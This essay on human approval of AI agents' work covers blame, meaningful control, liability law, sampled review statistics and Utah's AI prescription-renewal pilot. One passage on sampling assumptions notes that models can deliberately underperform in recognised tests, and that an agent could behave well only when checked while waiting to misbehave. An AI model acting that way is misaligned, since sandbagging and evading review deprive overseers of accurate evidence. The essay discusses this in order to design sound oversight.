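Elish chose these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The paper is also about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. It includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer, not the technicians. The technicians had seen no sign of a malfunction, and investigators had worked for months before the story became public. An approver is presumably more likely to be blamed when the harm is public immediately and the log shows that the warning was on her screen.

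An experiment on car crashes supports Elish's argument. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer from 0 to 100. They also judged whether the driver could have taken control in time. Participants blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. A person who approves an agent's recommendation might attract more blame than these drivers, because approving is an action and the drivers only failed to intervene.

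### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a way to judge whether such blame is fair. It sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave good results only until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

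Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

To apply tracking to the engineer, suppose no other alarm monitors the payment service. That is a strong reason not to loosen this alarm, and the gate tracks that reason only if she would have refused the change because of it. If she approves alarm changes after a glance, she will approve this one whether or not another alarm exists. The catch rate is therefore a rough measure of tracking at the gate. At a catch rate of 14%, about six in seven harmful changes go live despite a good reason to stop them.

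Whether responsibility can be traced to the person who approves a recommendation depends on what she understands. She may know that others will hold her responsible, yet have no idea that the agent often misjudges alarms. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case in which nobody understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A software vendor and its customer could easily be in the same position.

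Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision, as it does when a drunk driver causes a crash. If a manager accepts 45,000 changes a week and leaves reviewers 13 seconds for each, the manager bears much of the responsibility for what they miss, but the reviewers bear some too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators should check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make this check possible. A reviewer who realises that 13 seconds is too short should therefore say so before something goes wrong.

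Neither condition requires someone to approve each action. People can have meaningful control over a system that acts alone within well-chosen limits, and someone who approves every action can still lack it. The conditions also leave the organisation to make a value judgment about whose reasons matter. In the database example, the agent followed an engineer's instruction to keep every feature rather than serving the organisation's interest in the cheapest repair. Philosophers and practitioners haven't settled on these two conditions alone. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of writing on health care, found 17 works that mention tracing and 12 that mention tracking, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

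### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer put a number on causal responsibility. Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits:

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *Z* is the action taken and *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible action. If acting and not acting are equally likely, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. If one of them is certain, it is 0. For a system that makes recommendations to a person, the human share is

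H(*Z*|*Y*) / H(*Z*)

where *Y* is the machine's recommendation and H(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation is known. If the recommendation always settles what happens, nothing remains uncertain and the human share is 0. If the action is unrelated to the recommendation, the share is 1.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 500 to act and 500 not to act, and an approver follows 97% of each kind. The organisation then acts in 485 of the first 500 cases and 15 of the others, which makes 500 in all, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

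−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19

and the approver's share is therefore about 0.19. The same calculation for other approvers gives:

| How the approver decides | Recommendations followed | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 0 |
| Usually agrees | 97% | 0.19 |
| Often disagrees | 61% | 0.96 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0 |

The measure's main flaw is that it tracks how far people depart from the machine's advice but not whether they have good reasons. Random disagreement, like the coin-tosser's, makes the action harder to predict from the recommendation, so it scores as human responsibility. An approver who refuses changes after careful study gets the same score as one who refuses the same number at random.

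The result also depends heavily on what counts as a recommendation. People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 61% of its plans, but every one of those requests is a recommendation to act. *Y* therefore never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty, and the formula gives a share of 1 to anyone who refuses even one request. The share would be far smaller if the calculation included the options that the agent discarded. If the agent considered 200 repairs for each fault and recommended one, and the approver accepted 97% of these recommendations, the human share across all the repairs considered would be about 0.02. This puts a number on the argument about the 199 hidden repairs and suggests that 0.19 may overstate an approver's influence.

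A low share doesn't prove carelessness either. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system that distinguishes targets from other objects, assuming a perfectly rational operator with independent information. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and both put the same values on the outcomes, the operator's share fell below 20%, even though the operator was right to defer. The share was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only stop it, though the model ignores time pressure. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can give someone a duty without much influence over the result.

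### How responsible people feel

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In their first experiment, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They saw rectangles and had to reject the defective ones, which were longer on average. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had classified the item as defective. The researchers controlled how accurate the students could be on their own by making the lengths easier or harder to tell apart. Each student worked with a weaker and a stronger system, then rated their own contribution with each from 1 to 7.

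| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Share with the best use of the system | Actual share | Contribution felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest departure from the model came when weaker students used the stronger system. They contributed 46% when they should have contributed 12%, mainly because they overestimated their own ability. They would have done better by following the light every time. Much of their extra "responsibility" therefore came from overruling a system that was usually right. An organisation that encouraged approvers to take a larger share of responsibility could get worse decisions.

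The students felt more responsible when they contributed more, but the statistical analysis suggests that this feeling depended most on how good the system seemed. A second experiment shows this more clearly. It involved 30 students, all weak judges, and two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One system balanced missed defects against false alarms as the students' own scoring did. The other caught nearly every defective item but also flagged 65% of the good ones. Students rated the second system as much less capable, and their felt contribution was 4.2 with it, compared with 2.3 with the first. Their actual share was also higher, at 85% compared with 43%.

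The participants were students judging rectangles for small payments, and an engineer who could lose her job over an outage may feel differently. If the result carries over, approvers will feel least responsible when they work with an impressive agent. They will still have the same formal duty to check, because an impressive agent can still be wrong about the payment alarm.

### The case for having no nominal approver

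If an approver has little influence, feels little responsibility and still takes the blame, the organisation might be more accountable without an approver. Nobody could then say an engineer had signed off the alarm change, so customers would ask why the organisation let an agent change payment alarms and whether the developer had tested the agent properly. The people who made those decisions had time to think about them and the power to choose differently.

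Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give this argument some support in *Humanwashing*, though they don't call for removing people. They compare vague claims of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing because such claims reassure the public without showing what the human does. They also cite Green's warning that requirements for human oversight can let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

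Experimental evidence points the same way. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged who was responsible when an AI system or robot did something wrong. When the system was supervised rather than fully autonomous, they held its supervisor more responsible and all the other parties associated with it less responsible. Adding a supervisor therefore seems to shift blame away from everyone else, at least in the public's eyes.

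But removing the approver also removes whatever protection she provided. At a 14% catch rate, the gate costs slightly more than it saves, so clearer accountability could reasonably justify dropping it. But the gate is worth $375,000 a week at a 90% catch rate, which is a lot to give up for clearer accountability.

Autonomy also does not ensure that anyone can explain a particular change. With no approver, the organisation has only the agent's records and a general account of its limits. Managers may say that "the system decided", an excuse that *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns people may use when they treat an AI system as the decision-maker. The argument works only if a named person owns the agent, knows how it tends to fail and has to answer for its actions. That person would also be well placed to meet the tracing condition.

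### What liability law does with the approver

A customer who lost money when payments failed would normally sue the organisation, not the engineer. California has made it harder for the organisation to blame the agent. AB 316, enacted on 13 October 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 316*, 2025) and in effect since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the reasoning is that computers can make decisions but can't be accountable for them, so the people and organisations behind them must be.

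The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with the defense that the law now bars. Its example of an attempt is a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

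AB 316 therefore supports part of the case for autonomy. An organisation in California doesn't need a nominal approver for someone to be legally answerable, because it can't pass the blame to its agent. But the organisation isn't automatically liable. The injured customer still has to prove every element of the claim, which for negligence includes a lack of ordinary care, and the organisation can argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

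Defendants can still present evidence that others were at fault, so when several companies are involved, responsibility may be unclear whether or not a person approved the recommendation. Suppose one company supplied the agent and its customer used it to loosen the payment alarm. If an engineer approved the change, the supplier would probably point to her approval as evidence that the customer was at fault. If nobody approved it, the supplier could argue that the customer was careless to leave payment alarms to an agent.

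An organisation can also benefit under other laws from having a person involved, even nominally. The GDPR protects people against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may want to show that someone took part. The SCHUFA judgment limits the benefit of doing so where that person draws strongly on the machine's score. Wilson and colleagues add that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to claim a human was in the loop without saying what the human did.

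Liability rules also do little to protect the engineer within her organisation. Even if it pays all the damages, it can discipline her, and colleagues may remember the outage as her mistake. Whether that is fair depends on the conditions the organisation gave her to work in.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs enough time to form a judgment, and the organisation can use evidence to decide how much. If reviewers catch 90% of planted faulty changes when given 10 minutes for each, the organisation can reasonably expect that catch rate when it allows 10 minutes, but it can't fairly blame them for missing more if it cuts the time to 75 seconds.

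She also needs information that would let her reach a different conclusion from the agent's. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists limited knowledge, short decision times and biased presentation among the reasons an operator may lack real control. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, includes in its full title the complaint that "the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road". To judge the alarm change, the engineer would need to know what else monitors payments, which alternatives the agent rejected and how often its past alarm changes caused trouble. She should be able to get this without repeating the investigation.

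An approver's authority has to match her duty. Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a role but lacks the power to carry it out. The approver should be able to refuse a change, ask for more tests or send it to someone who knows the service better. Her refusal also has to be binding. Suppose the agent's owner resubmits every refused change to a second reviewer, who also catches 90% of harmful changes but doesn't know about the first refusal. About 1.9 harmful changes a week would then go live instead of 1, because the second reviewer would approve about one in ten of the harmful changes the first had stopped.

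Protection for refusing is easy to overlook because most refusals will turn out to be unnecessary. If the careful reviewer described earlier refused all 59 suspicious-looking changes in a week, she would prevent $450,000 of losses and lose about $10,000 worth of good changes, plus some delay, using the same invented costs as before, so the organisation should want her to refuse them all. But her colleagues notice the delays and not the outages she prevented. If her manager judges her by how quickly she clears the queue or how often colleagues complain, she has good reason to approve changes that worry her.

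Fair blame also requires a standard other than the outcome. Even if reviewers catch 90% of harmful changes, one a week gets through, or about 13 a year for each of four reviewers. Punishing reviewers for every harmful change they approved would punish all of them, including the best. It makes more sense to ask whether the reviewer used the time and information available, and whether another competent reviewer would probably have noticed the problem. Showing the same change to a few colleagues, mixed in with other changes so that they don't know which one caused the outage, would give a fairer answer than hindsight.

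The approver shouldn't be the only person held accountable. Many software projects also place duties on whoever submits an agent's work. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, of which 118 had policies on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Some projects make the contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining the code. In the payment example, the contributor's equivalent is the person who set the agent's goal and let it propose changes to alarms.

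If the organisation can give its engineers proper working conditions for only 100 of the 1,000 changes, it should ask them to approve only those 100. If engineers also put their names to the other 900, customers would wrongly believe that someone had considered each change. The agent's owner can answer for those 900 instead, provided the owner can find out how many of them are harmful.

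## The case for approving a sample, and what a sample can control

An agent's owner can estimate how many of its unread changes are harmful by having engineers check a random sample. Approval by sampling also lets the remaining changes proceed based on the results. This appeals to organisations whose agents produce more changes than people can read, because the number of reviews needed to estimate the harm rate hardly depends on how many changes the agents produce.

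### Why a few careful reviews can beat many careless ones

Suppose the organisation with 1,000 weekly changes has 1,000 minutes a week to review them. Its engineers could spend one minute on every change, or pick 100 at random and spend 10 minutes on each. If 10 of the 1,000 changes are harmful and a 10-minute review catches 90% of the harmful changes it covers, the sample will catch 0.9 harmful changes a week on average. Reviewing every change for one minute stops more only if it catches over 9% of harmful changes. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands overall but only 5% late in long sessions, so either method could stop more.

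The sample is better for learning about the agents. Over ten weeks, careful reviewers would read 1,000 of 10,000 changes and find about nine harmful ones. If they know they catch 90% of harmful changes, they can estimate that about 1% of all changes are harmful. Engineers who skimmed all 10,000 with a 14% catch rate would find 14 of the 100 harmful ones, which would make the agents look about seven times safer than they are.

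Reading fewer changes also leaves time for more demanding review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part, any release that depends on the work has to wait. A meeting might last 90 minutes, which is practical for a few dozen pieces of work a year but not for every change.

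The sample to check has to be chosen at least partly at random. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a team whose agents open 40 pull requests in a week. The team reviews the six that touch payments, skims a few others and merges the rest once automated tests pass. Such a team tends to look at large changes in familiar code, though a small configuration change can do as much damage. If the agents' error rate doubled, the team would have no way of noticing.

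### Holding a batch or auditing it later

For about a century, factories have decided whether to accept goods by inspecting a sample. Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. Testing a bullet means firing it, so the military couldn't test every bullet it planned to use. Sampling also makes sense when checking everything would cost too much or take too long, and those reasons apply to agents' work. The method isn't limited to physical goods, as the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists records and administrative procedures among its uses.

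A factory that inspects by sample holds each batch until the result is known. Under the same rule, the organisation would hold the week's 1,000 changes, review 100 drawn at random, and release the other 900 only if those 100 passed. If they failed, engineers would read the rest or send the whole batch back to the agents.

In a later audit, all 1,000 changes go live as the agents propose them, and engineers check 100 afterwards. The engineers may find the same problems, but by then the harmful changes have taken effect.

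Holding a batch delays every change in it. If waiting costs an average of $50 per change, as in the earlier example, holding 1,000 changes costs $50,000 a week, compared with $1,500 for reviewing the sample. Holding therefore suits changes that can wait, such as routine alarm adjustments, while a later audit suits changes that someone can undo cheaply. A change that is both urgent and irreversible needs its own approver.

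### The chance of finding a problem

Suppose each change has a chance *s* of entering the sample, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the harmful changes they read. Each harmful change then has a chance *sc* of discovery and a chance 1 − *sc* of escaping. If there are *k* harmful changes and these chances are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *sc*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

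1 − (1 − *sc*)ᵏ

With 10 harmful changes, a 10% sample and perfect reviewers, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Other catch rates give:

| Catch rate | Chance of finding at least one in a week | Within four weeks | Harmful changes not found each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 98.5% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 61% | 98% | 9.1 |
| 14% | 13% | 43% | 9.9 |

Careful reviewers will almost certainly learn within four weeks that the agents make harmful changes, but they will find only about one in ten of those changes. Careless reviewers will probably find none in that time.

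The number of audits needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if people can't explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they can't explain 5%, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

Holding the batch gives more protection than a later audit because a failed sample stops everything else. For a batch of *N* changes with a sample of *n* and a probability *P* that the batch passes, NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives a formula for the reading this takes, assuming that people review every change in a failed batch:

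average number of reviews = *n* + (1 − *P*) × (*N* − *n*)

If one harmful change is enough to fail a batch and reviewers miss nothing, *P* is 35% in the running example. A batch that passes still contains all 10 harmful changes, so an average of about 3.5 go live each week instead of 10. But most batches fail, so engineers read almost 690 changes in an average week, which takes about 115 hours. Sampling therefore saves less than a third of the work of reading every change.

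The saving is much larger with better agents. If only one change in 1,000 were harmful, 90% of batches would pass and engineers would read an average of 190 changes. The harmful change would still go live in about nine weeks out of ten.

False alarms can ruin the scheme. If reviewers wrongly refuse one good change in 20, they will refuse about five in a clean sample of 100, and more than 99% of clean batches will fail. A second engineer therefore has to confirm that a refused change is harmful before the batch fails. Checking five or six changes a week takes about an hour.

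### What a clean sample shows

Suppose engineers review 300 random changes and find nothing harmful. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3/300, or 1%. This is the rule of three, which works well for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. Regulatory guidance on medicines also relies on it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

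Finding no errors in a small sample shows very little about the error rate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes agents that find research papers on human-AI collaboration and extract the results. An audit agent checked the extractions from 30 random papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, up to 10% of papers could contain such an error, even if the audit agent missed nothing. The researchers also checked 30 papers themselves at each step, and sensibly call this a sanity check.

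If reviewers catch only a fraction *c* of harms, the limit becomes 3/(*nc*). With a 14% catch rate, 300 clean reviews are equivalent to 42 perfect ones, and the harm rate could be as high as 7%.

To show that fewer than one change in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers must check 30,000 changes and find no harmful ones. At 10 minutes each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, and at 100 a week they would take nearly six years. The 1989 military standard warns against using its sampling plans for defect rates below one in 10,000.

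Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If a model's harm rate is initially judged equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, 520 tests with no harm lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result would lower it only to 44%. Kaur concludes that tests that find no harm are good evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones.

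The total number of changes barely matters to any of this. Cooks can judge a large pot of soup from the same spoonful as a small one, provided they stir it. But the number of harmful changes behind a given rate grows with output:

| Changes produced | Highest harm rate after 300 clean reviews | Harmful changes this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1% | 10 |
| 45,000 | About 1% | 450 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1% | 10,000 |

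(The limit for 1,000 changes is really about 0.8%, because the engineers have read nearly a third of them.) *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also calculates expected failures as the failure rate times the volume.

Reviewing a fixed percentage doesn't solve this. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the share people check falls from 10% to 5%. The article is partly right that this weakens oversight. If 1% of decisions are harmful, the number of harmful ones that nobody checks rises from 9 to 47 or 48 a week. But the insurer also checks 250 decisions instead of 100, so it knows its error rate more precisely.

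For some rare harms, software can do more than a person reviewing a sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This method is useful for judging a model, but it only works for harms that a program can recognise, and a program may not detect that a loosened alarm was the only one protecting payments.

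### When the arithmetic fails

All these formulas assume that the changes engineers read resemble the ones they don't. The 1989 standard calls for batches of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. A week's output from several different agents is not such a batch, so the organisation should sample database changes and alarm changes separately.

A new model can also make old evidence irrelevant. If the vendor updates the model every month and engineers review 100 changes a week, they never collect more than about 400 reviews of the same version. Even if none of those reviews finds harm, they can't show that the harm rate is much below 0.75%. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends increasing scrutiny after a model change, a shift in the data, or a jump in complaints or human overrides.

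Agents' mistakes also tend to come in groups. Prove AI, a software vendor, gives the example of a company that samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three errors, which suggests that 1.5% of all the invoices are wrong. If all three errors come from one supplier's layout, however, nearly all of that supplier's invoices may be wrong and nearly all the rest right.

If engineers draw individual changes at random from a finished batch, grouping doesn't bias their estimate for that batch. It does make the estimate a poor guide to future batches, since next week could bring a new workflow that is wrong every time. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this effect in seven collections of agents' work, most of which had many attempts at each task. In six of them, the correlation between outcomes on the same task was between 0.25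 and 0.81. (At 1, all attempts at a task succeed or fail together.) With about *m* attempts per task and a correlation of *ρ*, *n* attempts carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. One collection had 520 attempts at only 13 tasks, which made it worth about 30 independent attempts.

Ignoring this leads to false confidence. Gan and colleagues tested a standard method for deciding how much of the checking to leave to an automated judge. The method was supposed to exceed its error limit no more than 5% of the time, but in the collection of tasks where it did worst, it exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time when they redrew the tasks at random.

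In the running example, suppose the 300 clean reviews cover 30 workflows, with 10 changes from each and a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 55 independent reviews, so the harm rate in new workflows could be over 5% instead of 1%. The organisation learns more from reading one or two changes from many workflows than from reading 10 from each of a few. Grouping does help with repairs, because an engineer who finds one bad change and traces its cause can often fix the rest of the group.

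Some harm comes from several changes together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task. Evaluators test it 10 times at each stage, and it never succeeds. They want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Changes to a live system normally stay in place, so an agent that gradually gained access to the payment system would be closer to the second case.

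Counting harmful changes also treats them as equally bad, so an organisation could estimate its harm rate very accurately and still go bankrupt. In the earlier example, a change that costs $50 million occurs roughly every two years, and a random 10% sample with a 90% catch rate has only a 9% chance of finding it.

The formulas also assume that agents behave the same whether or not anyone is checking. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform in tests they recognise. Sampling finished work is safer than staging a test, because the agent has already acted by the time the organisation chooses what to check. This works only if the organisation draws the sample after the batch closes and keeps the selection method secret from the agents. If engineers always review Monday's changes, an agent could behave well only on Mondays. Even a secret draw gives little protection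 against an agent that behaves well thousands of times while waiting for one opportunity to misbehave.

Finally, reviewers can only catch problems that are visible in what they're given. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to assess agents while they run. An agent might leak a customer's name in a search and then recommend a good alarm change. Engineers should therefore also see the log of how the agent arrived at each sampled change, although this won't prevent a leak.

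### Reading more where mistakes cost more

A random 10% sample gives a change to the login system the same chance of review as a change to a test server. Manufacturers vary inspection by how serious a defect would be. GD-OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), the US munitions maker's rules for its suppliers, normally requires them to inspect every safety-critical characteristic. It lets them sample the others, with a default tolerance of 0.40% for major characteristics and 0.65% for minor ones. An organisation that uses agents could also set tolerances by severity. tianpan.co suggests 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions.

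Suppose, as before, that the riskiest 100 of the 1,000 weekly changes include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. With perfect reviewers and 100 reviews a week, the organisation could divide them in several ways:

| How engineers spend 100 reviews | Harmful changes found | Reviews of the other 900 changes |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.0 | 90 |
| 80 among the riskiest, 20 among the rest | 6.4 | 20 |
| All on the riskiest | 8.0 | 0 |

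Putting every review into the riskiest group stops the most harm, but the organisation then never learns whether it sorted the changes correctly. The 80–20 split catches 1.6 fewer harmful changes a week but lets the organisation check its sorting. The check is slow because 20 reviews a week make only 260 in a quarter. If all 260 are clean, the organisation can conclude only that the harm rate among the other 900 is below about 1.2%. That is enough to reveal a disastrous mistake in the sorting rules but not to confirm that they work well. Bodkin and colleagues also combine the two approaches, choosing some audits by signs of risk and others at random.

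Anyone who adds up the results has to account for the unequal sampling. Engineers read one in 45 of the low-risk changes, so each harmful change they find there stands for about 45. In the riskiest group, each harmful change they find stands for 1.25.

*MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard from 1996, requires manufacturers to screen every item automatically for critical characteristics, or to use a process designed so that it can't produce the fault. The manufacturer then samples to verify that the screening works. This is close to having an automated reviewer check all 1,000 changes while people sample the ones it allows. If the reviewer catches 83% of harmful changes, it lets through an average of 1.7 a week, and a random 10% sample would find at least one of those in only about 16% of weeks. People could measure the reviewer's catch rate much faster by planting harmful changes for it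 to check.

### When to check more and when to stop

Sampling protects people only if bad results lead to action. Under the 1989 standard, inspectors tighten their checks when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return to normal checks after five consecutive batches pass. They may check less than normal only after at least 10 consecutive batches have passed with few defects and production is steady. If five batches fail under the tightened checks, sampling stops until the manufacturer has corrected the cause.

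An organisation whose weekly batches failed 65% of the time would soon reach that point. It would then have to review everything, narrow the agents' permissions or fix whatever was causing the harmful changes. Most of the protection comes from these responses, because one repair to an agent can prevent far more harm than the sample catches directly.

Changes often arrive continuously instead of in batches. For continuous production, *MIL-STD-1916* tells inspectors to check every item at first and start sampling only after an unbroken run of good ones. They go back to checking everything if they find a defect, if production stops for more than three working days, or if conditions become unstable. Suppose the organisation requires 300 clean changes in a row and then reads a random 10%. With perfect reviewers, the long-run averages are:

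| Harm rate | Share of changes people read | Harmful changes that go live per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.9 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.09 |

This rule is attractive because it gives bad agents more attention without a manager having to decide that they deserve it. But it is hard to staff, because an organisation that usually needs 17 hours of review a week must be able to find 167 as soon as an engineer discovers a harmful change. If it can't, it has to pause the agents, and it should commit to doing so in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep them running.

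Stopping future changes doesn't deal with those already live. After a critical defect, the military standard requires the manufacturer to prevent delivery of defective items, find the cause and check every item still available. If the inspector found the defect while sampling, everything made since the last good item also needs inspection. An organisation that finds a loosened payment alarm should similarly search for every alarm the same workflow has changed, including any it changed in weeks when the sample was clean.

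### Controlling a process and controlling each decision

When a sample passes, the organisation has evidence about the process that produced the changes, but nobody has judged the changes outside the sample. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes this explicit in a method for deciding which answers an AI system may release without review. Experts evaluate a limited number of answers, and the method uses their verdicts to choose a rule for releasing the rest. It aims to guarantee that the error rate among released answers stays below a limit *α*, with a small probability *δ* that the chosen rule fails to achieve this. With *α* at 1% and *δ* at 5%, the organisation could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of released answers were wrong, but it wouldn't know which ones.

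For many purposes, a good process matters most. Manufacturers have moved in this direction, and the Department of Defense (1996) introduced its newer standard to encourage suppliers to prevent defects instead of relying on inspection to detect them. If agents make thousands of small, reversible alarm changes, the organisation should care mainly about the total harm and whether it is falling. An engineer who improves the agents' tests may reduce that total more than one who approves individual changes.

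The customer whose orders failed after an agent lowered their request limit wants instead to know why the agent made that one change. If the change wasn't in the sample, the company has the agent's log but no human reasoning about the case, as Prove AI points out. The company can truthfully reply that 99.9% of its changes are harmless, but that explains why it trusted the agent, not why this decision was right. For a decision about someone's job or loan, that reply may also fall short of what the law requires.

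The acceptable harm rate therefore depends on how much damage a single failure does. At 45,000 changes a week, a rate of 0.1% means 45 harmful changes. If each costs $1,000 to notice and undo, the organisation loses $45,000 a week, which it may reasonably accept in return for the agents' work. If each costs $50,000, it loses $2.25 million a week. If a single change could expose every customer's data, a low harm rate isn't enough, and an engineer should decide on each change of that kind before it takes effect.

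## Sampled review in medicine, brokerage and auditing

Some institutions already review a sample of decisions instead of every one, even when a bad decision can injure people or cost them their savings. US brokers and auditors have done this for decades. Utah is testing whether human review of an AI system that renews prescriptions can go from checking every renewal to checking a sample.

### How Utah's pilot works

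In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company, and covers about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

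A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

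| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample. The signed agreement is stricter because it starts sampling only in phase three.

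The state has since changed how it counts the 250. The agreement counted patients across the whole pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move.

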